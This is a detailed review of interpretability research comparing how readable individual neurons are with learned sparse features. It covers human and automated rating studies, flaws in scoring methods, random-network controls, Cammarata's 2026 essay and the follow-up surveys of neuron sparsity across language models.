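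Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. Most descriptions predicted the activations poorly. Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, scored 0.8 or higher, and Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found an average score of 0.16 in a sample of 400. The low scores were partly due to how GPT-4 wrote the descriptions. When OpenAI announced the work, it acknowledged that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and reported that scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its descriptions.

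Even the highest-scoring descriptions matched their neurons' behavior only loosely. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, sampled 300 of the 1,700 top-scoring neurons and tested them on new sentences. The neurons fired on 64% of the words and phrases that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the text on which the neurons fired. One neuron described as responding to days of the week did not fire on "Thursday" but fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300, descriptions with higher simulation scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

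Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the choice of test passages. Each simulation score came from ten passages, five where the neuron activated most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000" and "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the five random passages have a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake.

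Bills and colleagues studied neurons, whereas Bricken and colleagues compared neurons with learned features in their one-layer transformer. Adam Jermyn, a member of Bricken's team, rated 162 units without knowing which were neurons. Polysemantic neurons can seem to have a single meaning when judged only by their strongest activations, so the team divided each unit's range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals based on his confidence in a hypothesis, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the unit's effect on the next token. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considered any score above 8 quite interpretable.

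Anthropic's language model Claude gave the same ranking. It predicted activations better for features than for neurons. It also used the descriptions to judge which next tokens a unit makes more likely, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

The ratings were blind and Claude's agreed with them, so the rater's bias is unlikely to explain a gap this large. But the comparison used one human rater and one very small model. In a layer with only 512 neurons, neurons may respond to more unrelated things than usual, because so few must handle every kind of text. The team also left out 460 of the 4,096 features, which were never or almost never active.

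### Larger comparisons

Paulo and colleagues compared neurons with learned features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each unit from 40 passages. It then tested the description on 100 passages that activated the unit, spread evenly from weak to strong activations, and 100 that did not. To make the neurons as sparse as the features, the team counted a neuron as active on a token only when it was among the 32 most active. The table gives median scores.

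| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Features with randomly assigned descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Features of an untrained SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features (residual stream) | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features (MLP) | 0.79 | 0.79 |

On Llama, the neurons did no better than features that point in random directions. Counting the 256 most active neurons instead of 32 slightly lowered the neurons' scores in both models, except on Llama's detection test, where the scores stayed the same. Paulo and colleagues don't report separate scores for positive and negative activations, so their results don't show how signed neurons would do.

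Transcoder features scored higher still. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained SAEs and transcoders on the same MLP layers and rated about 500 features from each. On Pythia 160M, a small language model, transcoder features averaged 85.4% on fuzzing against 74.6% for SAE features, and 0.46 against 0.28 on simulation. These dictionaries had 32,768 features, with 32 active on each token. The transcoder damaged the model's predictions slightly more than the SAE did. Adding a skip connection, a matrix that maps the layer's input directly to its output alongside the features, reduced the damage below the SAE's and kept the high ratings. But the matrix then computes part of the layer's output, and the ratings don't cover that part. The experiment did not include neurons, so concluding that transcoder features are more readable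 than neurons requires combining it with other comparisons.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest comparison with human raters. The team recruited 481 people for three experiments on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activated a unit, nine contrasting images, and two new images. Participants picked the new image that they thought shared a pattern with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would be right half the time. The team tested 80 neurons per network, each paired with one dictionary element.

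| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original design | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched image categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched image categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second experiment addressed a flaw in the first. If all the activating images show monkeys and all the contrasting ones show something else, participants can choose the monkey without noticing what pattern activates the unit. Colin and colleagues therefore looked for contrasting images from the same or related categories, which widened the gap between dictionary elements and neurons from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points. Assuming that participants either recognised the pattern or guessed, they recognised it in about 70% of trials with dictionary elements and 52% of trials with neurons. The team's inspection of the trials suggested that the correction only partly worked.

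The dictionary elements came from non-negative matrix factorisation (a method that allows only positive directions and strengths), not from an SAE. For each neuron, the team took the 300 images that activated it most and split the layer's activations on them into ten directions. They then tested the direction that was most often the strongest across those images. Choosing the most common pattern among a neuron's top images makes a coherent set of images likely. The experiment is good evidence that clearer patterns underlie many neurons, but weaker evidence about dictionaries for a whole layer, which the team left to future work.

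The choice of unit also affected which network seemed easier to understand. ResNet50 did better than VGG16 when participants saw dictionary elements, but the two networks did not differ significantly when participants saw neurons. Earlier rankings of networks based on neurons alone may therefore be unreliable.

People can also recognise learned features in language models without a description. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used sets of five short passages. Four activated a feature, all within the same tenth of its activation range, and the fifth was an intruder that did not activate it. Paulo and Belrose did the rating themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features of the small model SmolLM2 135M, where guessing would give 20%. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude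 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, which supports using language models as raters for this task.

The same method can test whether a feature means the same thing at all activation strengths. Paulo and Belrose chose an intruder that also activated the feature, but more strongly or weakly than the other four passages did. If the feature marked only one thing, strong and weak examples should look alike. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak intruder among strong examples 51% of the time, so the meaning of many features does change with strength. Paulo and Belrose did not test neurons, so there is no directly comparable neuron figure for the 65%.

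Neurons can also score well if training makes them sparse. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model trained so that only a few neurons could be active at a time. GPT-4o-mini described 100 of that model's neurons and then classified held-out passages with an accuracy of 0.866, 43% better than for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. Bricken and colleagues had tried sparse training earlier and concluded that it could not prevent polysemantic neurons, and the newer score doesn't show that every neuron has one meaning.

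### Readable features from random networks

High ratings can show that a method has found what a network learned only if the method does worse on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. For the smaller models, the trained network scored higher, which fits an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues. They shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found that many of the resulting features responded to a single token. They could make little sense of the others.

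The scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that the network could no longer recognise repeated tokens. In the random-weight networks, a given token still enters as the same vector each time, and an SAE can find features for it. The team also measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks but stayed low in random networks, as one would expect from features for single tokens.

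Because of this overlap, a high average rating cannot show that an SAE has recovered anything the network learned. The features of a trained network can still be accurate. Even a random network passes on information about its input, so a feature for one word can describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues did not rate the neurons of the random networks, so their results don't show how much of the gap between features and neurons in the trained models comes from learning.

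A related control randomises part of the SAE instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with ones whose encoder or decoder is frozen at random values. The partly random SAEs did only 3–8% worse on a test that uses five features to recognise a concept. This test measures how much information the features carry, not how readable they are. For SAEs on image models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the standard measures of interpretability do not correlate with each other.

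### Scores without the description

Chen tested whether it is possible to score well on fuzzing tests without reading the description. Neuronpedia, a public website of learned features, stores the results of many such tests. In its tests on GPT-2 small, the software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. Chen wrote a rule that uses only the number of marked tokens and the number expected in inactive passages. Over 1,001 stored tests, its accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

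OpenAI's neuron data has a similar leak. The released files list each neuron's five most activating passages first. Predictions based only on this order have a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions using its descriptions on the same 400 neurons.

These rules show that a score's level is hard to interpret, but they don't show that the language models relied on the clues in the marks. When Chen removed those clues, neither the Llama scorer's accuracy nor the one published difference between dictionaries that Chen could recheck changed. On passages cut at random points, a scorer's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the real activations when it read the right description and at 0.013 when it read another feature's, so the descriptions do contain information. But the number of marks depends on how many tokens activate a unit, which can differ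 between neurons and sparse features. Chen's fuzzing tests cover only features, so they don't show whether this clue affects the gap in scores between neurons and features.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

Most of the automated tests allow only one short description per unit, which puts a polysemantic neuron at a disadvantage even if each of its meanings is clear. If a neuron responds to both legal citations and recipes, a description of the citations misses the recipes, and a description broad enough for both also covers much that doesn't activate the neuron.

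Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) give each unit five descriptions in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. Their method, PRISM, collects 1,000 passages that strongly activate the unit, groups them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster. It found several meanings, including quantities and indefinite articles, for one GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had labelled as possibly having a single meaning.

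To score a description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit it. The score is the probability that the unit is more active on one of these texts than on a random text, so 0.5 is chance. The original OpenAI descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons scored 0.64. The best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, but the average over all five was 0.65. The best of five scores will usually beat a single score through luck alone. The comparison has no baseline that picks the best of five ordinary descriptions, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from recognising several meanings.

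The method did not improve scores for SAE features. The best of its five descriptions scored 0.57 on GPT-2 small features and 0.54 on Gemma features, while single descriptions from another method scored 0.57 and 0.58. Several descriptions should help neurons more than features if neurons have more meanings, but these scores cannot rank the two because the neurons and features came from different models.

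*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also separates a neuron's activations into groups with different meanings. It then revises each description after checking it against the neuron's activations, and the revised descriptions predict activations better than descriptions written in one pass. Using several descriptions makes neurons more readable, but the explanation gets longer, and a reader who sees that the neuron is active must still work out which meaning applies.

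### Whether the network uses what the raters see

A rating measures how well someone can predict when a unit will be active. A unit can get a perfect rating even if later layers don't use it. To find out whether the network uses the unit, researchers have to change its activation and check whether the output changes.

Huang and colleagues did this with the OpenAI descriptions. In one type of test, GPT-2 XL completes a sentence such as "The year after 2023 is". The researchers replace the activations of some neurons with the values they take when the sentence contains 2000 instead of 2023. If those neurons represent the year, the model should now answer 2001. They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, choosing neurons by how well their descriptions had scored.

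Changing these neurons had about as much effect as changing the same number of random ones, except on numbers, where they did better than chance. Neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the concept had much larger effects. In the first layer, the 20% that tracked it best accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. The failure was therefore largely due to the descriptions, since other neurons in the same layers did carry the concepts. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough, and concluded that single neurons are not the best unit for this purpose. They did not run the tests on learned features.

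Separately from the ratings, Colin and colleagues used gradients to estimate how sensitive the network's output was to each unit. Dictionary elements mattered about as much as neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16. The elements that people found easier to recognise were therefore no less relevant to the network's decisions, although a gradient only estimates what an intervention would do.

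Paulo and colleagues rated learned features in language models by their effects. They strengthened a feature while Gemma 2 9B was writing, then measured how much the resulting text raised the probability of a description of the feature's effect. The effects of SAE features were easier to describe than those of random directions. But features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test than features with high ones. For example, one feature makes the model write words related to reputation, but no simple pattern in the text predicts when it is active. It would be rated as poorly understood based on its activations alone, but someone could still use it to steer the model.

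Paulo and Belrose describe a stricter test that covers a whole set of features at once. A language model predicts the features' activations from their descriptions, and the network then runs on the predictions instead of the real values. If the descriptions captured what the features contribute, the network should work almost as well as before. Paulo and Belrose got mostly negative results when they tried this in earlier work.

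## Surveys of how many neurons are readable and how many are needed

Most of the rating experiments used samples of a few dozen to a few hundred units, and neurons usually scored below learned features. In October and November 2026, researchers published surveys of neurons across whole language models. According to most of these surveys, the older ratings made neurons look much worse than they are. But the surveys don't all measure the same thing, and a model may still need hundreds of thousands of neurons for every token even if each one is easy to read.

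### Two old examples reread

The debate began with Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata had helped build the case against neurons, but in the essay he argues that he and much of the field misread their evidence. He calls the essay informal and describes it as a working hypothesis. He had co-written *Zoom In* and started OpenAI's 2023 project to describe neurons automatically, and he now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

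Cammarata disputes an earlier reading of the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues had seen no shape in its synthetic images that cats and cars share, but Cammarata now says they share a V. An article on his essay from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), lists other things that excite the neuron, including the pointed face of a fox, flames and the spray from a fireboat. Round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. The old synthetic images were misleading because the network's training photos contain so many cats and dogs. A search for the image that most excites a neuron therefore tends to add whiskers and fur, whether or not they are needed to excite it. Cammarata's team kept the search close to the activations that real photos produce, and also looked at what suppresses the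 neuron.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit in which a car signal appears to spread over several dog neurons. Olah and colleagues thought the network was storing the signal there for later layers to recover, but Cammarata says no later neuron reads that combination. According to 雷峰网's account of the new analysis, the "dog" neurons detect left-right symmetrical objects facing the camera, and they feed the circuits that classify both cars and dogs. Cammarata says he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other in print. If he is right, the best-known example of superposition in a real vision model is not superposition. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues still pack features together, but their synthetic features had nothing in common, so those networks could not have saved space by grouping related features.

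### Growth by small steps

Cammarata explains most polysemantic neurons by recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, comes to detect related things during training, and then comes to detect things related to those. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

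The two explanations lead to different predictions about which things share a neuron. Under superposition, things share a neuron because they rarely interfere with each other, so a researcher who knows one of them can infer almost nothing about the rest. Under recursive generalization, each is a small step from another. But a determined reader can find small steps between almost any two things. 雷峰网 repeats one chain that goes from rapeseed flowers through other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields to broccoli. Following a neuron through training, as Cammarata did, is a better check than inspecting the finished neuron, because the training record shows the order of the steps. An even better check would be a blind test in which raters try to pick out a neuron's real offshoots from a mix that includes offshoots from other neurons.

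InceptionV1's last layer had been another reason for pessimism, since researchers found almost none of its neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to an architecture that kept the late layers from learning properly, and to weak tools that made them look worse. He retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories instead of mixing unrelated things. For example, a small model might have one neuron for cars where a large one has several for different kinds of car.

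So having few neurons does not by itself make them messy, at least in this family of models. It is less clear how readable they would be to people outside the project. Colin and colleagues' participants recognised the pattern in only about half of the trials with neurons from two other image classifiers. For AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Cammarata could answer that AlexNet predates the architectural improvements he credits.

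He also tried to force superposition to appear. According to 雷峰网, his team took an InceptionV1 layer of 480 neurons that signals cannot bypass, cut it to 10 neurons, and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were interpretable. One covered curves and loops that ten separate curve detectors had handled before, and two covered circles. But this result may also fit the superposition hypothesis. Packing features together helps only when they are rare, as in the example of the three colours. Curves and circles are common in photographs, so a network would gain little by packing them. A layer whose features are rare would be a harder test.

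### Ninety per cent with one main job

Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its signed neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. By contrast, OpenAI's 2023 project counted 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons as interpretable by its most lenient measure.

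Part of the difference comes from the definition of "one main job", which includes small related offshoots, so the "iy" neuron could pass. The audit also counts each sign separately, whereas earlier experiments usually required a single description of the whole neuron. A neuron that detects one thing when positive and another when negative therefore counts as two units with one job each. If the two signs passed independently, both would pass in about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and many of those neurons would still have two jobs.

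Cammarata says that the share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one accepts as a single thing. For example, the audit includes a *Titanic* neuron that responds more weakly to other voyages and the steam engines of the period, and a Donald Trump neuron that responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. When he looked more closely at small samples and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He offers the percentages as a rough guide, and says he kept them partly because early reviewers felt lost without a number.

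Some apparent second functions were errors by the tool. In passages that seemed unrelated to the *Titanic*, the next word was "boat". The tool had used only the text before each token, while the neuron was helping to predict the text after it.

*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three sceptical reactions to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it greatly changed the big picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are shares of different things, so both can be roughly right. Someone could know what nearly every neuron responds to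 without knowing how the neurons together produce a program or a refusal. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

### Pruning a model down to its strong activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, measured much of what the essay had judged by inspection. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In this model, the chosen experts in one layer have 4,096 neurons in total. A shared expert also runs on every token.

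For each token, the team kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in each layer and set the rest to zero, leaving the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss on text rose by only 2.9%. This result addresses the worry about weak activations. If they are hard to describe but the model hardly needs them, an explanation can leave them out without losing much.

Average loss can hide damage to particular abilities, however, because most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict. In a separate analysis, Tigges and colleagues restore the model's reasoning with what they call double-negative activations, in which a gated neuron's activation is positive because both of its factors are negative. These activations tend to be small, since the Swish function never falls below about −0.28, so an activation's strength is an imperfect guide to whether the model needs it. With a gate projection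 of −1.3 and an input projection of −2, the activation is about 0.56, compared with about 5.7 when the projections are 3 and 2.

The paper reports that neurons have most of their downstream influence when their activations are above their own 97th percentile or below their 3rd, which together cover 6% of a neuron's activations. These percentages are measured differently from the similar ones in the pruning result, because pruning compares many neurons on one token, while a percentile compares one neuron's activations across many tokens. A neuron that is always strong could therefore survive pruning on every token, even when its activation is in the middle of its own range.

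### Grouping activations by what causes and uses them

Tigges and colleagues grouped the passages that activate a neuron by how the network processes them rather than by whether they look alike. For a given activation, they traced a subcircuit, meaning the earlier neurons that drove it and the later neurons that used its output. They then clustered each neuron's subcircuits and called each cluster a mode. Two passages belong to the same mode if the same parts of the network produce and use the activation, regardless of whether the passages are on the same subject.

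Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with nearly all of the causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. When several modes mattered, there were only a few, and the team could describe them. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but claim that the activations that matter serve a small set of functions.

A clustering method returns groups for any unit, and its settings affect how many. A small number of modes is therefore evidence in favour of neurons only if units that the architecture does not single out, such as random directions, have more modes or modes that are harder to describe. Tigges and colleagues include a set of random-direction baselines for this comparison.

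### Testing the written descriptions

AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. In 2023, GPT-4 had mostly just read a neuron's top passages, but these agents could also run experiments on it. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways. In the first test, a judge model used the description to predict whether a passage was one where the neuron fired or random text. It was right 95% of the time.

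This is far above the detection scores of 53–59% that Paulo and colleagues found for neurons in two older models, but the tasks differ. Their test included weak activations, and the model that wrote their descriptions could not run experiments. Random text also provides easy negative examples, because a description such as "mentions of Colorado" rules out nearly all of it. Such examples would not show whether the neuron also fires for Utah.

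Accuracy on a test set can also overstate how useful a description is for finding a neuron's activations in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and a judge using the description is right 95% of the time, both on passages where it fires and on passages where it doesn't. The judge finds 95 of the 100 but also picks out 495 passages where the neuron doesn't fire, so only 16% of its selections are correct.

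In a harder test, the model guessed a neuron's activation on each token from the neuron's description, and the team replaced the real activations with these guesses. For strong activations, the guesses undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron that could be undone. If ablation raised the loss by 10 units and 8 of those could be restored, 73% would mean about 5.8 units. This measure is more informative than a correlation because it weights each error by its effect on the loss. Paulo and Belrose had mostly negative results when they replaced a whole set of learned features with guesses in the same way. Replacing one neuron at a time is much easier, since the rest of the network still computes correctly and errors cannot build up, so the two results can't be used to rank neurons against learned features.

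The descriptions also made it possible to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions captured something that causes the neurons to activate, but not that they were complete. If a neuron responds to two things, a description of only one could be enough to write such text.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

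The 2023 descriptions, like most later ones, cover when a neuron is active. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron contributes in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which they wrote in the Anthropic Fellows Program. They interpreted the neuron's output vector, which is the same for every input.

To put an output vector into words, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced to find the concepts that a model is ready to express at a given point in its processing. A Jacobian is a matrix that lists how much each number in the final residual stream would change if one nudged each number in an earlier layer's stream. It differs from token to token, so the J-lens uses an average J̄ over a large number of positions. For an output vector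 w, the readout is

scores = U · norm(J̄w)

where norm is the model's final rescaling step and U is the matrix that turns the final stream into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens show what the neuron tends to make the model more likely to say, now or later in the text.

A two-dimensional example shows why the averaging step is included. Suppose "Paris" has the direction (1, 0) in U, "John" has (0, 1), and a neuron's output vector is (1, 0). Reading the vector directly suggests the neuron promotes "Paris". But if the later layers on average turn (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.9), the J-lens gives "John" a score of 0.9 and "Paris" 0.2 before rescaling.

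Averages of this kind can be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute gradients bad enough to corrupt the average. They describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and gives most of the bad clusters little or no weight. Even a clean average describes only a neuron's typical effect, which can differ from its effect in an unusual context.

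Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though it has a single effect on the output. This may explain part of the conflict with Paulo and colleagues, whose descriptions of neurons in the same family of models covered only inputs and did little better than chance.

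In about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This count excludes neurons that add one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative, because they never add both together. It also excludes the John neuron, although one could argue that a piece of software and an evangelist are two concepts that share a name. The shared name is enough for predicting the next token, but not for determining whether the model is representing the concept of hacking.

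Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Earlier work had suggested that a network represents the same concept differently at different depths, so that each layer would need its own list of meanings. Shone and Dunlap's finding would make neuron-based explanations shorter, because a reader could use one vocabulary for nearly all layers. A dictionary trained on a single layer needs further training or matching before it can be used this way.

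The third finding is that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues, who found no task on which one neuron was enough. Shone and Dunlap add that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, and that the model recalls it along several paths. The parts can therefore be readable even when storage is spread out, but explanations become longer and editing becomes harder, because removing one path leaves the others. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap then use neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models.

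### Larger models need more neurons per token

Goodfire's pruning figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a LessWrong forum post by the group inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token passes through the same MLPs, and six were mixtures of experts. The group capped the rise in loss at 2.9%, as in the Goodfire result, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

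In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
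| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters in every model family. It also varied a good deal between families. The smallest dense Granite model needed more neurons than the largest OLMo model, which has more than three times as many parameters.

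The length of an explanation depends on the number of neurons it has to cover. If every selection is equally likely, just stating which neurons are in use takes about 35,000 bits per token for the smallest Gemma 3 model and about a million for the largest. The earlier comparison with learned features used 64 signed neurons on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. If that model's share of needed neurons lies between those of the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, it needs an average of more than 2,000 of the 10,240 neurons in each layer when all layers are pruned together. Sixty-four neurons can therefore match 64 learned features fairly well and still leave out much of what the model uses.

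The counts may be too high. Ranking neurons by activation ignores the length of their output vectors, so the rule may keep a highly active neuron that adds little and drop a less active one that adds more. A better rule could stay within the loss budget with fewer neurons. The budget is also stricter for larger models, because it is a percentage of the model's loss. If a small model has a loss of 3.0 and a large one 2.0, a rise of 2.9% allows the small model 0.087 of extra loss and the large one only 0.058. It is not obvious that either point accounts for a twentyfold rise in the counts.

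Counting the shared expert also raises Goodfire's own figure for the share of active neurons kept, from 7.8% to about 18% by inneratom-ai's calculation. This fits a shared expert of 512 neurons, since 832 out of 4,608 is 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, so that weak ones in the shared expert could also be removed, the model needed 12%, or about 550 per layer.

In mixture-of-experts models, the neurons inside an expert look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. But the router has already sorted the tokens, so an expert that receives mostly numbers will have neurons that respond to numbers. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when k-means, a simple clustering method, sorted the tokens instead of the router. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. This result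 may not hold for Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

The group tested whether models are clean in the sense of being sparse. Their results do not contradict Cammarata's main claim, since each of 286,000 neurons could have one clear job. They plan a labelling study to test the 90% figure. But a small error rate matters more when many neurons are involved. If the 1% rate that Shone and Dunlap found applied to all the neurons that OLMo's 7B model needs on one token, about a thousand of them would be adding two unrelated concepts.

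### Different standards for a readable neuron

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists five standards that researchers use for saying that a unit has a single meaning. It may fire on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, have a short description, play one causal role, or resist being split into smaller parts. A unit can pass one and fail another. The late-2026 surveys mostly chose different ones:

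| Survey | What it counts | What passes | Weak activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | signed neurons | one main job, with related offshoots | fewer neurons pass if one includes them |
| Tigges and colleagues | modes of each neuron, and scores of descriptions | few causal roles that a short text can describe | largely left out |
| Shone and Dunlap | cases of a neuron adding to the stream | no two unrelated concepts added at once | same output vector at any strength |
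| inneratom-ai | neurons needed on a token | no judgement of meaning | removed until the loss rises by 2.9% |

The Colorado neuron has two modes by the standard of Tigges and colleagues, but Cammarata could count it as having one main function if tornadoes are only a small, related offshoot. The John neuron could have two modes if different later neurons use its output in the two contexts, though Shone and Dunlap would still find one concept. Earlier researchers found that a neuron's description can also change with the choice of test passages.

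We can't tell from these percentages how learned features would do by the same standard. An agent that runs experiments, accepts related offshoots and ignores weak activations would probably write better descriptions of learned features too. According to 雷峰网, Cammarata found that SAE features responded to a several times broader range of things than the original neurons did. Bricken and colleagues and Paulo and colleagues found the opposite in language models, and a single result on vision models is weak evidence for a general rule.

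### Superposition outside the neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained models near full capacity compress features through superposition in the residual stream, but not in their MLP neurons. Compression is more necessary in the stream because, in Gemma 3 4B for example, its 2,560 dimensions have to carry the outputs of 10,240 neurons from each layer. Compressing features everywhere would also create too much interference, and Linsefors thinks the drawbacks of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefits.

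Linsefors also points to Bushnaq and colleagues, whose method found fewer pieces of the MLP weight matrices in use than there are MLP neurons. If the neurons held many more features than there are neurons, one would expect more pieces than neurons. This inference rests on the assumptions that the method found all the pieces and that pieces of weight matrices correspond to features.

A common objection is that language models store more facts than they have neurons. Shone and Dunlap's finding that a model retrieves facts along several readable paths suggests one answer, which is that a fact can depend on a combination of neurons without having a neuron of its own. A thousand neurons form nearly half a million pairs. But readable neurons help least with such facts, because a reader has to understand the combinations.

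*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026), published two months before the essay, states the older view that each neuron contributes to several features at once, depending on the context. It also describes a second difficulty, which would remain even with a perfect set of features. Units pass information through a narrow stream, so the vector that one unit writes will overlap slightly with the direction that another reads, even if the two units are unrelated. A weight calculated from that overlap makes the units look connected. Turner and colleagues call it an interference weight if it is useless or harmful.

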